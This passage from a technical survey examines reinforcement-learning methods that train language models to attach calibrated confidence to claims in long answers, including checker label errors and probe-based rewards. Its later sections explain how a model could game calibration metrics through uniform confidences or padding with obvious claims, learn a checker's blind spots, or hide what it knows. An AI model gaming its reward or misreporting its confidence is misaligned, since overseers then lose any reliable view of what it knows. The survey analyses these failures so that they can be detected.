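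This changes the model's incentives as well as reducing noise. The words of the answer never receive the calibration score, so the update does not directly reinforce deliberate errors marked 0. The balance between the correctness and calibration terms also matters much less than it does in a combined reward.

The paper argues that separation is necessary because accuracy and calibration require opposite changes to an overconfident model. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely raises average confidence, whereas calibration requires it to fall. As the main text presents it, however, the proof holds accuracy fixed when deriving the direction that improves calibration. Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones also raises accuracy. Because the confidence of a right answer can exceed that of a wrong one by at most 1, accuracy rises at least as much as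 average confidence, and the gap between them never widens. The reward curves in CURE also suggest that the two goals don't conflict. For a model that is nearly always certain, the calibration term agrees with the correctness term, and the problem is that it adds nothing new.

The experiments are better evidence than the proof. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. RLCR is the combined reward of Damani and colleagues.

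| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate credit | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO with confidence trained off-policy | 56.3% | 0.223 |

Separate credit halved the calibration error and added 3.5 points of accuracy. How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the baseline. The model trained only on correctness scored 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did, and the lower score is still slightly above RLCR's, by less than one point. Asking for a confidence therefore seems to have lowered accuracy more than rewarding it did.

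The last row makes the case for DPO less clear. Off-policy training, such as CURE's DPO stage, uses answers that the current model did not just write. It made both accuracy and calibration worse in DCPO, worked better than GRPO in CURE, and performed about the same as GRPO in LoVeC. CURE's off-policy pairs separate confidence from content, but DCPO already does this by assigning credit to each separately, so an off-policy stage has less to add.

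DCPO also steadies its target by averaging the verdict on each answer with the success rate of the whole group, so if three of eight answers are right, the target for each moves towards 0.375. Long answers have no obvious equivalent, because different biographies make different claims. For an implicit question such as Marsh's birth year, a program could use the share of the claims answering it that are right, but it would first have to decide which claims answer the same question.

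### How GRPO's scaling can cause overconfidence

GRPO can also undo a proper scoring rule when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose Marsh did study at Edinburgh with probability 0.7, and a group contains two answers that make this claim, one with a confidence of 0.7 and the other with 0.9. Under the Brier score, the higher confidence earns 0.08 more if the claim is true and 0.32 less if it is false. On average it loses

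0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04

so an unscaled update favors 0.7, as it should. The division makes the two gaps equal. Whichever answer does better gets +1 and the other gets −1. The higher confidence then has an average lead of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8, and the update favors 0.9. With two answers in a group, the more extreme confidence on the likelier side always wins, just as it does under a linear score.

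Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that larger groups have the same bias. Once the confidences cluster above 0.5, their rewards differ little when the event happens and a lot when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the large differences most, and these are the differences that penalize overconfidence. The shrinking gets stronger as the model becomes more confident, so the bias reinforces itself.

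They tested this with the log score, first on invented data with known probabilities. GRPO pushed the predictions to the highest and lowest values allowed. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. They compared GRPO with PPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ECE, invented data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
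|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost the same for all three, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern for the Brier score by calculating the bias, without training a model.

In these experiments, every prediction in a group shared one outcome. Sampled biographies usually differ in their claims, so some have more true claims than others, and these differences account for most of the standard deviation. Whether any one claim is true then has little effect on the division, so the bias should be weaker. LoVeC used the standard division and was well calibrated, which fits this explanation. The bias could return in full if a designer tried to remove content noise by having the model state several sets of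 confidences for the same fixed text. Dropping the division would be safer in that design and has no downside.

### Why joint training worked for short answers

Damani and colleagues raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69 through joint training with GRPO and a Brier term. In CURE, a similar combination raised AUROC only from 0.605 to 0.620. Several differences between the two setups could explain the smaller gain, but no experiment has isolated their effects.

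The most obvious difficulty is the number of claims. A short answer has one verdict and one confidence, so each training update gives fairly direct feedback on that confidence. In a long answer, that feedback is mixed with the effects of luck on every other claim.

Errors were also much more common on HotpotQA. A model that always states a confidence of 1 can lower its Brier score by the square of its error rate if it states its average accuracy instead. That reduction is about 0.14 per question at 62% accuracy but about 0.03 per claim at CURE's 84%, so CURE's reward does much less to discourage always stating 1. This would make confidence harder to train as models become more accurate, unless the designer includes enough questions that the model gets wrong, as Damani and colleagues did by removing passages.

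The training runs also differed in size, with Damani and colleagues using 20,000 questions and CURE's joint runs making one pass over 4,000 prompts. CURE's joint reward also gave credit for padding. CURE's joint training might have done better with a longer run and a sounder reward.

LoVeC gives the best reason to think joint training may still work for long answers. Its GRPO version trains the text and the confidence tags together and ranks sentences well. But judging by the printed examples, its answers have only about half a dozen sentences, and almost all of its reward concerns confidence. The reward does little to encourage factual accuracy, which stayed about the same. CURE's joint reward targeted both accuracy and confidence, and the easier goal dominated training.

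CURE's ablations compare a shared reward with separate stages, but they don't test joint training in which the reward for each confidence number depends only on its own claim's score. If joint training of this kind matched the staged method's AUROC, the benefit would come from matching rewards to individual claims, and a developer could drop the extra stage.

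## Where the correctness labels come from and what their errors do

So far the label z has meant whether a claim is true. In training, z comes from a program that searches for evidence and uses a language model to judge the claim against it, and this program makes mistakes. A proper scoring rule rewards the model being trained for reporting the probability that the program will label a claim true, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true.

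### From a biography to a list of verdicts

Most checkers follow the procedure that Min and colleagues introduced in *FActScore*. One language model splits each sentence into claims. A search tool retrieves five passages from the Wikipedia page of the person being described, and another model reads them alongside the claim and answers "True" or "False". Human annotators who revised the splits divided claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

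Human checking cost about $4 per biography. Two annotators gave the same label 88% to 96% of the time, depending on which system wrote the text. About 70% of their disagreements concerned claims open to interpretation. For instance, it is debatable whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article includes the word "inventor", but Alexander Graham Bell had invented the metal detector decades before Fischer patented one. When annotators disagree on a claim like that, no checker can match both of their labels.

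VeriScore, the checker that Chen and colleagues adapted for training, extracts only verifiable claims and searches Google instead of Wikipedia. Their faster version used 32 H100 GPUs to run a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model and generating its answers took 40.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

Min and colleagues' best automatic estimates of a system's precision came within two points of the human annotators' figure. That is good enough for ranking systems, but claim-level training uses the individual verdicts, which were much less reliable. The table compares two checkers on ChatGPT's biographies, where human annotators found 58.3% of claims supported. F1 here measures how well a checker finds the unsupported claims. The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the other two.

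| Checker | Estimated precision | F1 | False claims passed | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 65.1% | 80.2 | about 26% | about 7% |
| Llama with retrieval and a word-probability test | 58.7% | 70.5 | about 30% | about 21% |

The Llama checker's average is almost exactly right because it accepts about as many false claims as it rejects true ones. ChatGPT is more accurate on individual claims, but most of its errors are false claims it accepts. In a sample of 30 ChatGPT errors, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence.

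These are 2023 models, and newer checkers are probably better. But Chen and colleagues did not compare the verdicts used in their training with human labels, because of the cost, so the error rate is unknown.

### Claims that no one can verify

Sometimes a search finds no evidence for or against a claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million claims twice each using web search. Of these, 11.6% were labeled "insufficient information", including those on which the two checks disagreed.

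*FActScore* counts a claim without evidence as unsupported. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims about little-known people against the whole web and found that three were true. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that was on Google Books but not mentioned in Wikipedia.

The choice of label matters a good deal. Suppose a search settles 80% of true claims but only 40% of false ones, because real events leave more traces than invented ones. Suppose also that every verdict it reaches is correct. The table shows which stated confidence gets the best expected Brier score for each of two claims about Elena Marsh.

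| Treatment of an unsettled claim | Edinburgh (p = 0.7) | Medal (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Label it wrong | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Label it correct | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Label it 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Leave it out of the reward | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Marking a claim correct whenever the evidence doesn't contradict it, as Binary RAR does for whole answers, is the most dangerous way to treat unsettled claims about obscure subjects. It makes 0.64 the best confidence for the claim that Marsh won a medal, which is almost certainly false. Leaving unsettled claims out distorts confidence less, but under a reward of z − ε it lets the model avoid the penalty for guessing by making claims nobody can check, such as "Her colleagues admired her."

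Labeling unsettled claims as wrong is the only treatment in the table that never pushes confidence above p. It also discourages the model from stating true facts about little-known people, so it works best with a search that covers more than Wikipedia.

### What label errors do to a proper score

Suppose the checker passes false claims at rate a and rejects true claims at rate b. The probability that a claim gets the label 1 is then

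p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the probability that the claim is labeled correct, so this is now the best confidence to state. The table shows it for the Marsh claims, first with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, then with the rough rates for the ChatGPT checker above.

| Claim | p | a = 0.1, b = 0.2 | a = 0.26, b = 0.07 |
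|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 0.95 | 0.765 | 0.90 |
| Born in Scotland | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Studied at Edinburgh | 0.7 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Born in 1931 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Won the medal | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The model becomes calibrated to its checker's labels. The confidence that earns the highest expected reward stays between a and 1 − b, however sure the model is that a claim is true or false. With the lenient checker in the last column, a reader would see a one-in-three chance that Marsh won the medal.

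As long as a + b is below 1, random errors of this kind don't change the order of the claims, so they leave the best possible AUROC unchanged but harm calibration. A developer who knows the two rates can correct the confidences after training with p = (c − a)/(1 − a − b). Alternatively, the scoring program can replace z in the Brier score with (z − a)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass then counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. This makes p the best confidence again, but the reward becomes noisier. Either correction requires human labels for a sample of claims to estimate a and b. Labeling 250 biographies at $4 each would cost about $1,000 and provide several thousand labels.

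Label errors also change which claims are worth including. With a fixed cost ε per claim, a claim raises the expected reward only if

p > (ε − a)/(1 − a − b)

At ε = 0.6, the cut-off becomes 0.71 with the first pair of error rates, which narrowly excludes the Edinburgh claim, and 0.51 with the second. Checker errors may also make a strict cut-off impossible. If a designer sets ε to 0.95 for medical doses and the checker rejects 20% of true claims, even a claim that is certainly true loses reward on average, so the model earns the most reward by mentioning no doses. An ε of 0.95 works only if the checker rejects fewer than 5% of true claims.

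### Errors with a pattern

The correction for a and b assumes that errors affect all claims alike, but they often follow a pattern. Min and colleagues found that several of their checkers accepted the unsupported claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although a Wikipedia passage described him as Canadian. A model trained with such a checker would earn full credit for guessing nationalities from surnames and stating them with a confidence of 1.

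For that kind of claim, a is close to 1 even if its average across all claims is low, so a single correction for the whole training set can't fix the problem. Whenever a exceeds ε for some type of claim, including a claim of that type raises the expected reward even if the claim is certainly false. Training therefore teaches the model which false claims get labeled correct.

The risk is greater when the checker and the model tend to miss the same errors, as they may in RLFH, where the model judges its own claims against Wikipedia passages. In an early version of their project, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model, using its own written judgments as the reward, and it hallucinated more. Chen and colleagues warn that their model may have learned VeriScore's quirks. Their final evaluation used different language models from the training reward, but both followed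 the VeriScore procedure, so the evaluation might miss an error in the procedure itself.

### Reward models that hallucinate

A cheaper way to get labels is to train a reward model to predict the checker's score from the question and answer, without looking anything up. Its predictions are reliable only for facts it has learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a reward model scores claims about facts it hasn't learned.

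They first trained two reward models to judge short answers as correct or incorrect. For both models, half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. For questions beyond the models' knowledge, the training answers were all correct for the first model and all incorrect for the second. As test questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly predicted "correct" and the second "incorrect", whatever the answer was, because each had learned a default prediction for unfamiliar subjects.

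Kang and colleagues then used this finding to train Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. FActScore was too slow to run during training, so they used it only to label examples for two reward models, giving +2 for each correct fact and −3 for each wrong one. With these values, including a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being correct is above 0.6. The "standard" reward model learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, which has more factual knowledge than Llama. Some of those answers were correct on points that Llama could not judge, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar material high scores. The "conservative" reward model learned from Llama's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it gave low scores on those subjects by default.

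On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward, while the conservative one did not. Llama models trained with the two reward models produced about the same number of true facts, but the conservative one led to far fewer false facts. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a model trained only by imitation invented a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described *Sam and Friends* as a series of short films featuring puppets.

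The conservative reward model lowers error rate a on obscure subjects and probably raises b. That suits a reward used only to choose which claims to include, since Llama's claims about those subjects are mostly wrong. If the same reward also scored stated confidence, it could train the model to state low confidence in the few claims it gets right about an obscure person. KLCF's small truth estimator also judges claims without evidence, so it could be biased in either direction, depending on its training data.

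### Using the model's internal features as the reward

Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire computed the reward from the activations of Gemma-3-12B itself. They trained probes on those activations using Gemini's labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data.

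When this probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the new text. Another probe estimates whether the retraction or correction succeeded. The reward is this estimate multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

During training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. If they read the model being trained, that model could learn to change its activations without changing what it writes. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a similar reward for agents that search for documents and also keeps the judging model frozen so that the reward doesn't shift during training.

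The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of that reduction depends on keeping the probes running when the model answers. The table breaks down the reduction, using averages over three training runs.

| Setup | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
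| The same, counting only errors left after corrections | 7.4 |

Training alone removed about 10% of the errors without reducing the number of claims, which stayed at about 63 per answer. Inserting corrections had the largest effect, because the model wrote more carefully after them. Part of that effect needed no training, since corrections also made the original model more careful.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, the same budget would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. These figures exclude the cost of having Gemini label the data for the probes.

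The probes also captured information that the model's written scores missed. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 responses to each flagged claim. When the probes chose among them, the chosen response corrected or retracted 34% of the real errors, compared with 22% when the model chose using its own written scores.

Label errors still had visible effects. In the final system, about 85% of flagged claims were false, and the probes caught 56% of the false claims. They also mistakenly flagged about one true claim per answer. The model stood by 29% to 44% of these true claims before training and almost none afterwards, probably because the reward probes had learned only from responses to false claims, so defending a true one earned no reward. In one answer, the model wrongly wrote that it had never heard of the court case the user had asked about, then kept discussing the case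 and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong in a similar way.

This reward trains the model to retract and correct claims, but doesn't score the probabilities it states. The probe that flags false claims could provide labels for scoring those probabilities, since its estimates were well calibrated on held-out data. But Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the final answers. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand, but the probes and then the model could still learn a mistake that Gemini makes consistently, without lowering the measured results. Prasad and colleagues suggest sending claims to a more expensive checker when the probe is unsure, which would reduce the cost of checking but not remove Gemini's errors.

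### When only the final answer has a label

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer but not the steps that lead to it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write its solution as a series of steps, each with a confidence and a short reason for that confidence. They combined the confidences into one number, c, and used the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

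One version multiplied the steps' confidences to get one for the whole solution. This is correct if the steps are independent and the final answer is right only when every step is. Ten steps at 80% then give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That is a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution, so the reward gives the model little reason to lower its confidence in each step, even though it may be tens of percentage points too high.

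In practice, errors tend to occur together. Suppose ten steps are either all right or all wrong, with equal probability. The calibrated confidence for each step is 0.5, but multiplying the ten confidences gives about 0.001. For the product to equal 0.5, the actual probability that all ten are right, the model has to state about 0.93 for every step.

The other version used the lowest step confidence as the confidence for the whole solution. To give the solution 11%, the model has to mark at least one step 11%, and its best choice is the step most likely to be wrong. The weakness is that the reward ignores the exact confidence of the other steps, as long as each is higher.

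The table shows results on BeyondAIME, again with the smoothed calibration error. GPT-5 judged the individual steps.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Steps: AUROC | Steps: calibration error | Whole solution: AUROC | Whole solution: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.617 | 0.456 | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Product | 0.741 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.166 |
| Minimum | 0.788 | 0.258 | 0.863 | 0.220 |

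The minimum was better for individual steps and the product for whole solutions, as expected from the reasoning above. So a model can learn something about the correctness of its steps without step labels. The confidences are still poor as probabilities. The minimum version had a Brier score of 0.251 on steps, slightly worse than the 0.249 it would have scored by giving every step a confidence of 53.7%, its average accuracy. GPT-5 also had access to whether the final answer was right, which may have influenced its verdicts on the steps. Some of the AUROC may therefore come from telling good solutions from bad ones, without identifying the faulty step.

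Wu and colleagues also considered using the critic, which had predicted success on whole solutions well, but it did not work for individual steps. Its prediction fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that caused it.

A biography has no final answer to check, so the nearest equivalent is a verdict on whether every claim is correct. The chance that all five Marsh claims are correct is 2.4%. If the claims were independent, the product of honest confidences would be right on average, but so would the product if the model gave each claim a confidence of 0.47. The minimum of the five confidences would be wrong even for an honest model, because matching the 2.4% chance would require a confidence of 0.024 for the medal claim instead of 0.1.

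Claims in a biography also depend on each other less than steps in a proof do. A wrong step in a proof usually spoils the result, so checking the final answer gives some information about every step. But a biography can get Marsh's birth year wrong and still be right that she studied at Edinburgh. Labels for whole biographies can't separate these two claims unless the model is trained on many biographies that contain one without the other.

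## Telling honest confidence from a gamed score

Calibration figures can be misleading even when every claim is labeled correctly. If 80% of a model's claims are correct and it gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.16, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

A Brier score means little without the share of correct claims, a, beside it. Stating a for every claim gives a score of a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.05 at 95%. A model that learns more facts can therefore improve its Brier score without learning anything about its own doubts. If a calibrated model varies its confidence, its score is

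a(1 − a) − Var(c)

where Var(c) is the variance of the stated confidences. For the five claims about Elena Marsh, honest confidence gives 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. The 0.10 is the part that comes from knowing which claims are shakier than others.

A trained model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence barely separates correct answers from wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on TriviaQA, the version of their model trained only by imitation had an ECE of 0.020 but an AUROC of 0.56. The Rewarding Doubt model had nearly the same ECE and an AUROC of 0.86. On WildHallucinations, a collection of topics that people had asked chatbots about, untrained Llama-3-8B had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.215 for the sampling method LUQ. Yet its confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the checker's ratings, compared with 0.57 for LUQ. The untrained model's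 calibration error was 0.24 on biographies, so its low error on WildHallucinations was probably a coincidence.

### How the choice of claims changes the figures

In a long answer, the model also chooses which claims the metrics cover. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 1 to obvious claims, and all of them are correct. It assigns 0.8 to every hard claim, and only half of those are correct.

| Claims in the answer | Correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
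|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hard | 50% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 20 hard, 20 obvious | 75% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 10 hard, 20 obvious | 83% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 20 hard, 60 obvious | 88% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.93 |

Every figure improves down the table, although the model is equally wrong about its hard claims in every row. AUROC can be inflated too, because it rises when the model gives "Marsh was a person" higher confidence than a wrong guess about her birth year.

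Selection can also make an honest model look worse. With honest confidence on all five Marsh claims, AUROC is 0.87. If the model sensibly leaves out the birth year and the medal, AUROC falls to 0.72 with no change in the model's knowledge, because the remaining claims are harder to tell apart.

This makes it hard to compare models on answers they wrote themselves. In the biographies that Liu and Wang tested, accuracy rose from 45.7% for the untrained model to 65.9% after all their training, while ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The two models made different claims, so these figures can't show whether training made the model better or worse at judging a given claim.

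### Confidence on a text the model cannot change

The cleanest remedy is to keep the text the same. In Zhang and colleagues' version, called "iterative tagging", the original model writes an answer, and the trained model then gives each sentence in turn a confidence from 0 to 10. The trained model sees the question, the earlier sentences and their scores, but it cannot reword or drop anything. For biographies, the table compares the results with those for answers the trained models wrote themselves.

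| Model | Calibration error, own text | Calibration error, fixed text | Rank correlation, own text | Rank correlation, fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.111 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, imitation only | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma, GRPO | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
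| Gemma, DPO | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The models trained with GRPO or DPO rank sentences about as well on the fixed text as on their own, so they did not get their good rankings by writing easy sentences. Only Gemma after imitation alone fails this test, with its rank correlation falling from 0.71 to 0.55. Calibration error is less stable. With GRPO, it triples for Gemma on the fixed text but falls by more than half for Llama, so testing only one of these models would have been misleading about the other.

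When Zhang and colleagues hid the model's earlier scores, the rank correlation on WildHallucinations fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for GRPO and from 0.60 to 0.52 for DPO. They suggest that earlier scores help the model judge the current sentence instead of the whole passage. But the model had always seen its earlier scores in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format.

Having a model rate its confidence in each claim of a fixed text tests how it judges claims, but not how it chooses which claims to make. A model could give honest ratings for the claims in a biography someone else wrote and still fill the biographies it writes with trivia.

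### Checking what the model left out

Recall against a reference list falls when a model leaves out facts to improve its calibration score. If the list for Marsh includes her university and birth year, a model that omits both gets lower recall, however good its calibration looks. Liu and Wang measured recall on FactRBench for this reason. The list has to include facts that are hard for the model, or leaving them out won't lower its recall.

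Weaker checks can miss reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues compared answer length, factuality, vocabulary and sentence variety before and after training, read 100 answers from each reinforcement-learning method, and found no sign of it. These checks would catch very short or repetitive answers, but a model could replace "born in 1931" with "born in the twentieth century" without changing the results much.

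Another test is to filter each model's claims by confidence until the same share is wrong, say 10%, and then count the correct ones. For the answer above with 20 hard and 20 obvious claims, the model can keep all the obvious claims and five of the hard ones, chosen at random because they all have the same confidence. On average, 22.5 of those claims are correct. A model that gave its correct hard claims higher confidence than its wrong ones could keep at least 30 correct claims. Adding 40 more obvious claims would raise the first model's count to 67.5, so the test should include only claims about facts on the reference list. If the list covers just the hard claims, the first model can't get its error rate below 50% at any threshold, so it scores 0, while the better model scores at least 10.

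The spread of confidence values is the easiest thing to check. When about 95% of confidences are above 0.9, as in CURE's joint runs, they can't separate the claims by much. A wide spread doesn't by itself show that the confidences are honest, since random numbers are also widely spread, and adding obvious claims can widen the spread.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the confidence scores the model ranked below its top choice. For a false sentence about the AI model MiniGPT4, the version trained with GRPO ranked 2 first, followed by 3, 4 and 5. The imitation-trained version ranked 0 first and 10 second, so it was not treating the numbers as a scale, even though 0 was a reasonable score for a false sentence. This is only one example, but a developer could run the same check on thousands of sentences.

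### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

A model may learn to report low confidence on the kind of question it trained on without learning to notice its own doubt. Testing it on a new subject helps show which it has learned. Models trained with RLCR, for example, lost much of their calibration on new tasks. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained models on mathematics and then tested them on six other datasets, including trivia, science and multi-step questions. Their method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning.

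| Model and training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

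On subjects other than mathematics, RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5-7B's ECE by two-thirds, but AUROC barely changed. The model learned to state lower confidence without getting much better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy of 47% every time. Qwen3-8B learned far more about which of its mathematics answers were correct, but little of that carried over to other subjects.

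The RL-ARC reward may itself encourage low numbers. It starts from RLCR's reward, z − (c − z)². For a correct answer it subtracts a multiple of (c − r)², where r is the confidence in the reasoning, and for a wrong answer a multiple of r². If both multiples are 1 and the model sets both numbers to earn as much as possible, the best c is

p / (1 + p(1 − p))

For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.58, so the reward is not proper and favors understatement. On unfamiliar subjects, where models are usually overconfident, understating confidence lowers expected calibration error (ECE) whether or not the stated confidence reflects anything about the question.

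Lee and Lee also trained a separate program to predict which of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.83 on mathematics but only 0.57 outside mathematics, so using a separate program to judge the answers did not solve the problem.

### Calibration to the world and faithfulness to belief

So far the standard has been whether claims turn out to be true. Faithful calibration instead requires the stated confidence to match the model's own belief. If a model confuses Marsh with another botanist and gives the same wrong birthplace in 19 of 20 samples, stating 0.95 would be faithful to its belief even though the claim is false. A model that marks every claim 0.8 and happens to be right 80% of the time is calibrated, but its scores don't show which claims it firmly believes and which it is guessing.

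Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train for faithfulness. Their method, RLMF, has the model state a confidence c after each sentence. They measure the model's belief in that sentence, g, by sampling 20 other answers to the same question. Each answer scores 1 if it agrees with the sentence, 0 if it contradicts it and 0.5 if it does neither, and g is the average score.

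The main reward is the average of 1 − (c − g)² over the sentences, with a weight of 12. Correctness and ordinary calibration each have a weight of 1, and two format rewards have a weight of 3 each. After each answer, the model also estimates how well its confidences match its beliefs. The program then computes Z = 1 − d², where d is the difference between this estimate and the share of sentences where c and g differ by less than 0.1. When an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z, so accurate self-assessment strengthens the update.

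One reason for this design is that a direct reward for self-assessment is easy to game. A model could state poorly calibrated confidences, always predict that it had done badly, and earn the reward because that prediction was correct.

Training used 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set about mostly obscure people and works. Half were the questions where the model's rating of its own honesty was highest, and half were those where it was lowest. The tests covered ten sets, including PopQA, SimpleQA, school science, mathematics and questions with no answer. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between c and g, weighted evenly across the model's range of beliefs. Liu and colleagues define the Brier score here as a comparison of the model's belief, rather than its stated number, with correctness.

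| Model | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, though both expressed uncertainty in words rather than numbers. A second stage of RLMF turns numerical confidence levels into verbal hedges and keeps nearly all of the faithfulness.

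The Llama results show that a model can improve on one standard while getting worse on the other. RLMF made the model more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but its beliefs became worse at predicting whether its answers were correct. At 41% accuracy, assigning a belief of 0.41 to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.24, better than the 0.26 in the table. Qwen improved on both standards. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote gibberish, which may explain some of Qwen's large gain over that method.

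Faithfulness scores, like ECE, can be gamed. If beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1, a constant confidence of 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average and scores 0.75, which is higher than either GPT-5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Llama. The paper gives 0.5 as the score for a constant confidence, but under the same assumption its formula gives that score only for a constant 0 or 1. RLMF did not get its score by giving a constant confidence, because it was about equally faithful at every level of belief, while a constant 0.5 would be faithful only for beliefs near 0.5.

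A model can also make the test easier by narrowing the range of its beliefs. If they all lie between 0.8 and 1, a model that always states 0.9 scores about 0.95. RLMF scored 0.82 on Llama and 0.81 on Qwen under an older version of the score, which covers the full range from 0 to 1, so narrowing doesn't explain its results.

For long answers, the way RLMF measures belief is a bigger worry. Suppose two of the 20 other biographies support the claim that Marsh studied at Edinburgh and the other 18 don't mention her education. The measured belief is 0.55, even if the model would answer "Edinburgh" every time someone asked. A reward for matching that number would train the model to understate its confidence.

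### Can a reward detect understatement?

Simple understatement of confidence is detectable. If a model gives claims a confidence of 0.7 and 95% of them are correct, the gap shows up in its expected calibration error (ECE), and its Brier score is worse by an average of 0.0625 per claim than if it had reported 0.95.

A model can misreport its confidence and still look calibrated by mixing strong and weak claims. Suppose it makes equal numbers of claims with p = 0.95 and p = 0.45, can tell them apart, and marks them all 0.7. Its calibration is perfect, but it loses an average of 0.0625 per claim compared with honest reporting, so training pushes it towards honesty. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would get the same score, so the score alone can't identify which model is misreporting.

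Every reward computed only from confidences and correctness labels has this limit. It gives the same score to a model that hides its knowledge and a model that lacks it if both produce the same pairs of c and z. A model can also hide a fact by omitting it, or by writing a falsehood in its place and giving that falsehood a confidence of 0.

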